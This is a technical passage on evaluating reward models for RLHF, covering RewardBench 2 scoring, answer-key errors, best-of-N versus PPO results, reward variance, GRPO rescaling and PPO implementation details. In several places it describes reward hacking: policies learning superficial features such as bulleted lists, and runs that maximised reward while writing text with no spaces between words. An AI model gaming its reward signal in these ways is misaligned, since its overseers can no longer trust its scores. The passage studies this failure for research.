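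| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is correct | Majority vote among models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as appropriate | GPT-4o applied a rubric, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Wrong answers came from altered prompts |
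| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | Manual check |

### How an item is scored

One mathematics question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is that it is acute and scalene. In three wrong answers it is obtuse, and in two of those the reason given is that 80° is more than 90°. If a reward model gave the right answer 1.9 points and the wrong ones 0.4, 1.2 and 2.3, it would have ranked the right answer above two of the three wrong ones, but it would get no credit because the third scored higher.

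Random guessing scores 25% under this rule. A reward model that orders 80% of pairs correctly would score about 51% if its three comparisons were independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice it would score somewhat higher, because all three comparisons involve the same correct answer.

The Ties domain needs a different scoring rule. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score them all about equally. The Ties score combines two tests. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and the second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. If red gets 3.0, green 2.6, violet 2.2 and brown 1.0, the reward model passes both tests. If red gets 5.0 and violet 1.4, with the others unchanged, it still passes the first test but fails the second. A policy trained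 on those scores would gain more by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet, so it would learn to answer "red" every time.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each Ties question counts almost five times as much as a Focus question. The top reward model in the published table, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, scores 84.1 overall, with 98.4 on Focus but 66.3 on precise instructions.

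### Errors in the answer key

Some of the remaining mistakes are errors in the benchmark's official answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models' answers to seven benchmarks, including both RewardBenches, to find questions on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. Land also worked on RewardBench 2. Of the RewardBench 2 questions analysed, the method flagged 7% in Safety, about 10% in Factuality, Mathematics and Focus, and 21% in precise instruction following.

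A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since strong models can make the same mistake. Across all seven benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. One common cause was a mechanical labelling rule, such as a program that marks an answer right for meeting a constraint even when another answer serves the user better.

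The audit also raises doubts about the top scores. On flagged questions from the preference benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with the official answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for comparable reward models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them. Skywork hasn't released the data, so Land and Bikel can't tell which, and they treat the result as a reason to investigate, not proof. In either case, part of the model's lead may come from reproducing the benchmarks' mistakes.

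### Choosing among 16 answers

Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark with best-of-N sampling using Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. 113 reward models scored the answers, and the team graded only each reward model's highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

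The benchmark score and the average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, where 1 means all the points lie on a rising straight line. Factuality was the best predictor among the six domains. Mathematics predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

The correlation depends partly on the choice of language model. The team tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but these got more of their 16 answers right, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less. With these models, results on the seven tests no longer correlated even with one another, so the team used the weaker model. A developer whose language model already does well on the task may learn less from a benchmark score than the 0.87 correlation suggests.

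### PPO results level off

The team then used 17 reward models in PPO. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu comparison data, with β set to 0.05. For each reward model, they tried several values of the other settings and reported the best checkpoint's average score on nine tests. The starting model averaged 54.1.

Nine of the reward models came from the same family of Tulu models as the policy and were trained on comparisons that included the PPO prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, close to the 60.3 of a model trained by DPO on the same data. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the nine is −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models.

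The benchmark did identify bad reward models. The team deliberately trained three on flipped preferences. These scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. A low benchmark score is therefore a useful warning, but above about 50 points, higher scores brought no further improvement in the policy.

The levelling-off may also be due to the tests used on the policies. Many of them measure knowledge and problem-solving, which preference training can improve only so much in an 8-billion-parameter model. Human judges might have noticed differences between the nine policies that these tests missed. The experiment also used just one starting policy and one reinforcement-learning setup, so the 50-point threshold may not apply elsewhere.

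### High scores, poor policies

Three of the other reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model. They had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but the policies trained with them improved very little. Two more started from the Tulu SFT model but had been trained only on the Skywork comparisons, which use different prompts from those in PPO. The policies trained with these two also did worse than those trained with the nine matched reward models.

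The same thing happened with other benchmarks. The paper's appendix gives scores on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore style, and on both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), one based on human preferences and the other on correct answers. These are the averages for each group:

| | Matched to the policy (9 models) | Built on Llama Instruct (3) | Trained on Skywork data only (2) |
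|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 60.6 | 71.4 | 66.5 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| RM-Bench | 67.3 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.1 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.1 | 64.2 | 59.4 |
| Best-of-16 result | 51.9 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| PPO result | 60.1 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

The Llama-based reward models score higher than the matched ones on all the benchmarks and in best-of-16 sampling, but the order reverses under PPO. Over all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72, but without the three spoiled models it is about −0.72. Leaving those models out also lowers the correlation with best-of-16 results, from 0.91 to 0.65.

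The two Skywork-trained models are less clear-cut. Malik and her co-authors describe all five mismatched models as good at best-of-N sampling and poor in PPO, but these two also did worse than the matched group at best-of-16. They scored above that group only on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and their scores were uneven across domains. The best Tulu-based model trained on Skywork data scored 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, whereas the best one trained on Tulu data scored 71.3 and 74.3. Since Factuality was the best predictor of best-of-16 results, checking the separate domain scores would have given a developer some warning.

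The evidence about the starting model is stronger, because the team trained some reward models that differed in little besides their starting model. It trained three of them on both sets of comparisons for one epoch at the same learning rate. The two built on Llama Instruct scored about 72 on the benchmark, and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. The one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored lower on the benchmark, at 68.0, but its policy scored higher, at 60.4.

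Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to take the data and training settings of a top-scoring reward model and apply them to a model from the same lineage as the policy, rather than use the top-scoring checkpoint itself. SFT demonstrations are easier to reuse because a developer can download them, train on them and test the resulting model directly, whereas a downloaded reward model can have excellent scores and still be unsuitable for a particular policy.

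The paper doesn't explain why lineage matters. Llama Instruct and the Tulu models were all trained from Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference comes entirely from their later training. Reducing β to 0.0325 didn't remove the effect. One possible cause is that reward models slightly favour text from models in their own family. When the team had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, each family of reward models ranked its own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. This preference could pull the policy towards another model's style without improving its answers, but the team didn't test that explanation. The effect may also depend on the setup, since OpenAI found that InstructGPT's reward model worked about equally well when trained from several different models, though all of them were versions of GPT-3.

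### Why selection is easier than training

In every RewardBench 2 category except Ties, the reward model has to pick the best of four finished answers. Best-of-16 sampling is nearly the same task with more answers, so it isn't surprising that results on the two agree.

Best-of-16 also keeps the policy close to its starting point. By the formula given earlier, it moves the distribution of answers by about 1.8 nats, while some PPO policies in the simulated experiments moved more than 200. In the earlier example, an overrated feature appears in one answer in a million. The 16 sampled answers would include that feature for only about 1 prompt in 60,000, but PPO could make it dominate the policy's output.

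PPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores, while best-of-N uses only their order, so two reward models can rank every benchmark item the same way and still lead PPO to different policies.

### Results with other policies

Later studies found the same problem with other models. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, higher scores on the first RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to better chat results after RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark scores, one of which steadily improved a policy while the other made it collapse.

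In a broader test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. They used ArmoRM, a separate reward model, as a proxy for true quality.

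Reward models that were more accurate on the RewardBench 2 prompts tended to produce smaller improvements in the trained policies. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These results don't apply directly to the official benchmark score, because Shang and colleagues left out the Ties domain and used ArmoRM to determine which answers were better. They do support the view that a reward model should be tested on prompts like those used to train the policy.

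Shang and her co-authors think accuracy fails partly because it treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose a reward model gives a good answer 0.2 points and a worse one 0.5, while the policy's answers to that prompt average 1.0. This wrong ranking lowers the reward model's accuracy. But it does little harm in training, which generally makes answers with below-average scores less likely, so neither answer would become much more likely.

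Some reward model errors can help training. In a simplified model of training, the pressure to make an answer more likely is its probability times its reward minus the policy's average reward, with the subtraction done first. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is then 0. The pressure is 0.05 for the best answer and 0.40 for the mediocre one, so the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.9. The pressure becomes 0.095 for the best answer and −0.05 for the mediocre one, and the policy moves directly towards the best answer.

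Based on the argument about below-average answers, the team designed a revised accuracy measure that ignores a ranking error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the policies' gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. It requires samples from the policy, so the same reward model can get different scores for different developers.

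### A benchmark for individual preferences

The answers in RewardBench 2 are right or wrong by some stated standard, so it mostly avoids matters of taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular person wants. Its 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society come from an existing dataset that also records what each user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that covered those points and a "rejected" answer that avoided them. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's wishes. The chosen answers scored above 4.8 on all four measures.

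The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, where guessing would score 50%. In the main test, the reward models were given only the question and the answers, with no information about the user, so their success came from general standards that happened to match what individual users wanted. When the researchers added the user's past questions and descriptions of what they wanted, accuracy fell, presumably because the reward models had never been trained on this kind of input. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when another model first turned this history into a list of points the user would probably want covered.

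Ma and colleagues also checked their benchmark against best-of-16 sampling and PPO, using a policy with 500 million parameters. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than for two earlier personalised benchmarks. But the comparison included only six reward models, too few to support their claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. A random ranking of six models would produce a correlation of 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. Testing each model's accuracy on hundreds of questions per subject area doesn't make up for having so few models to rank.

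## Equal accuracy, different results: score spread and the reasons behind a verdict

RewardBench 2's choice of prompts may partly explain why its scores predicted PPO results only roughly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on the same prompts used for optimisation, but still found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Later papers suggest two reasons. A reward model may rank answers correctly but give them nearly equal scores, which slows training. Or it may pick the better answer because of something superficial, such as a bulleted list, which the policy then learns to produce.

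### Ten reward models, each in turn the judge

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each one. They optimised a policy against each reward model, using best-of-N or PPO with no KL penalty. Then they treated each reward model in turn as the true judge and the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated

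share of the possible gain = (J(proxy's policy) − J(start)) / (J(judge's policy) − J(start))

where J is the average score that the judge gives a policy's answers. If the starting policy averages 1 point, the policy trained on the judge 3 points and the policy trained on the proxy 2 points, the share is one half.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they aren't independent. The models also differed only in how many wrong labels they were trained on, whereas reward models from different developers differ in many other ways.

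If a proxy's errors were only independent noise, as in the earlier example where the gold score never falls, accuracy would settle the matter. The equations that Wen and colleagues derive for this case reduce to

rise in true score per point of proxy score = sin²(π(accuracy − ½))

which gives 0.5 at 75% accuracy and 0.9 at 90%. In their best-of-N experiments, however, some pairs lay well off this curve. With one model as the judge, the true score hardly fell as optimisation increased. With another it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some with similar accuracy. The proxies' errors therefore had some pattern that accuracy doesn't measure.

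Measuring accuracy differently made it a slightly better predictor of results. Testing the reward models on the policy's own answers gave no consistent improvement. For PPO, accuracy predicted results better when each test pair contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy towards the top of the quality range. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67, but most of this gain disappeared when the number of pairwise judgements was held fixed.

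Even a best-of-N trial can fail to show how well a reward model will work in PPO training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three standard ways of training a reward model gave similar best-of-N results, but two of them led to policies that quickly got worse under PPO.

A reward model's accuracy can predict a policy's results much better when the benchmark is closer to the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on policies trained with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

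### A correct ranking with almost no spread

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how far apart the scores are. They define the reward variance for a prompt x as

Var(x) = average of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² over answers y from the policy

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt. This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random. Answers that the policy almost never writes contribute little.

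Suppose a policy gives answers a, b and c to some prompt with probability 0.33 each and answer d with probability 0.01. Two reward models both rank d best, then c, b and a. In the simplified model of training used earlier, where the policy has one adjustable number per answer, the gradient p(r − r̄) measures how strongly training pushes to make an answer more likely.

| Answer | Probability | Score from model 1 | Gradient | Score from model 2 | Gradient |
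|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.005 | 0.1 | −0.134 |
| b | 0.33 | 0.51 | −0.002 | 0.5 | −0.002 |
| c | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.130 |
| d | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |

The gradient towards c is about 77 times as large with model 2 as with model 1, and the reward variance is 0.108 instead of 0.0024. Neither an accuracy test nor best-of-N sampling can distinguish the two models.

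Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training for any language model that produces its token probabilities in the usual way. The time T that the policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

T ≥ C · (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

The constant C depends on the size of the rise, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. Making the variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as the reward model's score. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so the parameters can't move far in a short time. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates gradients from samples.

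This is only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The bound is also loose. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 44, but the minimum times differ by a factor of only 3.5.

For simple policies like the one in the table, Razin and colleagues also prove that, whatever the starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model can get nearly all the other rankings wrong as long as it scores one very good answer much higher than everything else.

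They also prove that the better reward model can depend on the policy. A stronger policy might give c and d 49% each and a and b 1% each. The gradient towards d is now 0.12 with model 1 and 0.03 with model 2, because model 1 separates c and d, the two answers this policy usually writes.

A wide spread can also push the policy towards the wrong answer. For the original policy, model 2's gradient towards c is 26 times its gradient towards d. The policy will therefore probably settle on c first and may stay there for a long time, as in the earlier example from Shang and colleagues. If d is much better than c, model 2's fast start may not be worth having.

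### Testing reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they had first trained with SFT. They again used ArmoRM in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many prompts came with answers from the policy itself rather than from other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. They also trained a policy on ArmoRM's own scores. They put all the reward models' scores on a common scale.

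| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

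They trained the policies with RLOO for six epochs, with three runs per reward model. The compressed model was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward model's own score and at 0.83 with the rise in true quality. Accuracy on other models' answers, which benchmarks usually measure, correlated at −0.51 with the rise in true quality. An average of variance and accuracy predicted that rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

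These correlations rest on only six reward models, too few to distinguish 0.83 clearly from chance. Ranking the five learned models by variance also gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's answers, so either could explain which of them worked better. Only the compressed model separates the two, and nobody would build such a model except as an experiment. It shows that accuracy isn't sufficient, but it is weaker evidence of how often low variance is the problem in practice.

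The advantage of high variance was also mostly speed. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. A second experiment tested four public reward models with several policies. The reward model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model depended on the policy.

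Malik and colleagues found that reward models worked better in PPO when they were built from the same model family as the policy. Reward variance might explain part of this lineage effect, because such a reward model may give the policy's likely answers a wider spread of scores. The researchers didn't report the variance, so this is a guess.

### Rescaling the scores

Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling the scores didn't change the trends. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but it also multiplies the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

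Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, rescales scores separately for each prompt. It draws a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that this division distinguishes GRPO's treatment of rewards from RLOO's, since their ways of subtracting an average are equivalent up to a constant.

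If a group contains two copies each of a, b and c, the rescaled scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with either reward model, so rescaling restores the signal that was nearly lost with model 1.

The real differences between the scores of a, b and c have a standard deviation of 0.008 with model 1 and 0.33 with model 2. If each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, noise makes up about 86% of the variance in model 1's scores and 0.4% in model 2's. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change these proportions, but it gives both groups of scores the same weight in the update. A prompt whose answers differ only slightly in score then counts as much as one whose answers differ clearly.

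*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument and reports that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were noisy and took many different values, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the smallest possible squared error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is proportional to 1/(K × reward variance), where K is the number of sampled answers. If the reward variance were a hundredth as large, a developer would need 100 times as many answers to keep that minimum the same.

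In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a system that recommends items is rewarded according to how many people named each item. If only one list in a group contains an item that one person out of 40 named, rescaling gives that item the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One training run with these rewards broke down, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model, trained with a control on length, did not break down, and rescaling improved its results. The paper treats the breakdown as a worst case.

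Another method changes the rewards to increase their variance before applying GRPO. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) uses Razin and colleagues' theorem to argue that this speeds up training. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it shows only that higher variance lowers the minimum possible training time, not the actual time.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

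Some newer reward models are language models that write out a judgement of two answers before choosing one, so their reasons can be checked as well as their verdicts. In an example from *R-Align*, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and the other is clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its written reason is that the answer has a bulleted list.

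During training, the policy receives only the judge's verdict, which in these experiments was +1 if its answer beat a reference answer and −1 otherwise. The judge's reasons still matter, because if the judge favors lists, the policy can win by writing more of them. Such a judge may still look accurate on the fixed test pairs if the better answer there is often the one with a list.

*R-Align* introduces an F-score, the share of all comparisons in which the verdict is correct and the reasons match a reference judgement:

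F-score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons)

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference judgements. For HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people also explained their preferences, it combined three people's comments into one judgement. For RewardBench 2 and PPE's human preferences, it received the correct label and wrote a justification. Gemini then checked whether each reward model had identified the decisive reason.

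This score separated the two reward models mentioned earlier that had similar benchmark results but opposite effects on a policy. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate and Qwen3-14B was 74.1% accurate. The reasons didn't match in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's, so their F-scores were 30.6 and 44.5. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Over all the reward models used for training, the correlation with the policies' average results on HelpSteer3 was 0.366 for accuracy and 0.947 for the F-score. But there were only seven of these reward models, and RRM-32B has a large influence. The last two columns of this table give the correlations for the other six, recalculated from their published scores:

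| Benchmark | Accuracy, all 7 | F-score, all 7 | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The F-score still does better, but most of the large contrast on HelpSteer3 comes from one failed run. Predicting that failure is valuable because avoiding a collapse matters more to a developer than ranking several adequate reward models.

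The F-score and a training method designed to raise it come from the same paper, and two of the seven reward models were trained with that method. It rewards a model only when its verdict and its reasons are both right. Policies trained with the resulting models averaged 59.7 and 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for models rewarded for the verdict alone and 53.9 for the starting policy. These results support the method, but they are also part of the evidence for the F-score, so that evidence isn't independent of the method. In one comparison, however, training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its HelpSteer3 F-score from 44.5 to 40.1 but slightly improved the score of the policy trained with it, from 59.1 to 59.4.

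The F-score may partly measure how closely a model's reasoning resembles Gemini's. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and did the checking, and it also had the lowest rate of mismatched reasons on all three benchmarks. In a test on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, Gemini's checks agreed well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). People can also prefer the same answer for different good reasons. *R-Align* acknowledges this but argues that the decisive reason is usually clear, because strong reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had few mismatches. The reasons a language model writes down also may not be the ones that determined its verdict.

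### Measures that need the policy

A developer can take all of these measurements before starting reinforcement learning, but some require answers from the policy. A formula used by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, helps explain why. After a small training step, the average of any property f of the policy's answers changes by approximately

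η · Cov(f, r)

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance between the property and the reward among the policy's answers to the same prompt. If f is the reward itself, the covariance is the reward variance. If f is true quality, the covariance is the correlation between quality and reward multiplied by the spread of each. A reward model therefore needs both agreement with true quality and enough spread, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that variance and accuracy predicted more together than separately.

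| Measure | Needs the policy's answers? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a benchmark | No | Labelled comparisons |
| F-score | No | Reference judgements, a checking model and a reward model that writes reasons |
| Reward variance | Yes | Nothing |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | Yes | Labels for those answers |
| Harm-aware accuracy (Shang and colleagues) | Yes | Labelled comparisons |
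| Covariance with true quality | Yes | Scores from a better judge |

Wang and colleagues tested how well the covariance predicts the effects of changing a reward model, such as raising or lowering the reward for headings and lists. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and fixed their forecasts before training. They did this for six policies and eight altered reward models. In two of the eight cases, answers grew uncontrollably long, so the team excluded them under a rule set in advance. In the other six, the covariance explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps.

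Forecasting quality was harder. The team used two stronger reward models as stand-ins for the better judge and measured how much the trained reward model overrated the policy's answers compared with them. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the changes had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking. By step 200, the actual ranking had reversed under both RLOO and GRPO, although the ranking stayed the same for three ordinary upgrades to the reward model. When the team measured the covariance again partway through training, some of the incentives had grown or changed direction because the policy was writing different answers. A developer who relies on this kind of forecast would have to repeat it as the policy changes.

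## Rebuilding the reinforcement-learning stage: implementation details, seeds and bugs

A policy can turn out badly even if its reward model ranks answers correctly and spreads their scores well. PPO trains the policy on text the policy itself has generated, so a fault in one update affects the data for the next. Published descriptions also leave out many of the choices that make the procedure work. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's Reddit summarisation project with open models and listed 25 such details, but two of their runs still failed.

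### One PPO step

At each step of the reproduction, the policy summarises 512 posts in up to 53 tokens each, and the reward model gives each finished summary a single score. The frozen SFT model then calculates how probable it would have found every token, so that the program can charge the KL penalty token by token:

reward for token t = −β · (log π(yₜ) − log π₀(yₜ)), plus the reward model's score if t is the last token

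With β at 0.05, a token to which the policy gives a probability of 60% and the SFT model 30% costs about 0.035 points.

The program then compares the value function's predictions of the reward still to come with what happens next:

surprise = reward for this token + prediction after it − prediction before it

advantage = this surprise + 0.95 × the next one + 0.95² × the one after that, and so on

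Here is an invented summary of three tokens that the reward model scores at 3.0:

| Token | Prediction before it | Reward for the token | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | −0.03 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Second | 2.6 | −0.01 | −0.11 | 0.35 |
| End of text | 2.5 | 3.0 − 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The second token slightly lowered the prediction, but its advantage is positive because the summary ended up better than predicted, so PPO makes the token more probable.

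A poor value function can make the advantage misleading even when the score is right. If it had predicted 3.5 instead of 2.5 before the end token, that token's advantage would be −0.52, and PPO would make the policy less likely to stop there.

Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch, so a million summaries take about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates, compared with about 910 updates for SFT on the same posts. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls PPO inherently sample-inefficient because it keeps needing new answers. Generating them is slow because a model produces one token at a time, whereas SFT can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once.

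### Four models in memory

PPO trains the policy and the value function and keeps the reference model and the reward model frozen. A frozen model takes about 2 bytes per parameter in a 16-bit format. A model in training takes about 16, because the optimiser stores several extra numbers for each parameter. By this rule of thumb, SFT of a 6.9-billion-parameter model needs about 110 gigabytes, and PPO with four networks of that size needs about 250, not counting the memory for the text being processed.

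Huang and colleagues used eight H100 graphics processors, and for their largest policy they moved the reference model and the reward model into the computer's ordinary memory. GRPO and RLOO don't use a value function, which by the same estimate would reduce the total to about 140 gigabytes.

### Details that change the result

A language model stops by writing an end-of-text token. Many programs reuse this token as padding to make all the texts in a batch equally long. The SFT code then ignores the real end token along with the padding when it computes the loss, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate padding token.

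This mistake starts in SFT but does more damage later, because Huang and colleagues' reward model gives a valid score only at the end token. In one example, it outputs −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. A summary that never ends has no valid score, so they give it a fixed score of −1. They suspect that OpenAI did something similar.

The zero point of the scores normally doesn't affect PPO, but it matters here because unfinished summaries get a fixed score of −1. If typical summaries scored −3, the policy could gain two points by never finishing. Huang and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written summaries average zero, as OpenAI did. This doesn't fully remove the problem. In two examples in the paper, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scores a small SFT model's summaries at −3.4 and −4.0. If those scores include the shift, an unfinished summary would have scored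 higher. Even so, the final policies learned to end their summaries.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, causes a different kind of fault. PPO uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. On the first pass this ratio should be exactly 1, because the policy hasn't changed yet. With dropout on, the two calculations use different parts of the network, so the ratio moves away from 1 and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off in all three stages.

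They also start the value function as a copy of the reward model, citing earlier evidence that this improves the first updates and reduces drift. The copy's predictions in the middle of a summary are mostly meaningless at first, but it gradually learns to estimate the final score at every token.

For most of these details, the paper gives a reason but reports no training run that leaves the detail out, so it doesn't establish how much each one matters. It does compare runs with and without reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but at equal length they did about as well as policies trained without it. A developer who looked only at the win rate could have mistaken a change in length for a change in quality.

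### Results by size and seed

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5 judged the final summaries against those the posters had written.

| Model size | Reward-model accuracy | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Final policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | about 40% | Two runs won less than 20% of comparisons |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% | Better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model |
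| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% | Best run won nearly 80% |

At 6.9 billion parameters, the PPO policies also beat the SFT models at every summary length, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

In the two failed runs, the policies moved about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. With β at 0.05, the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward. Their total reward after the penalty was still higher than in the other runs, so they were the most successful by the measure PPO maximises. When the team read the summaries, it found whole sentences with no spaces between the words, one of which began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme".

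The reward model is the most likely cause of the failures, since the smallest one agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance. But held-out accuracy did not predict which runs would fail. Across the four seeds, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter reward models had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points.

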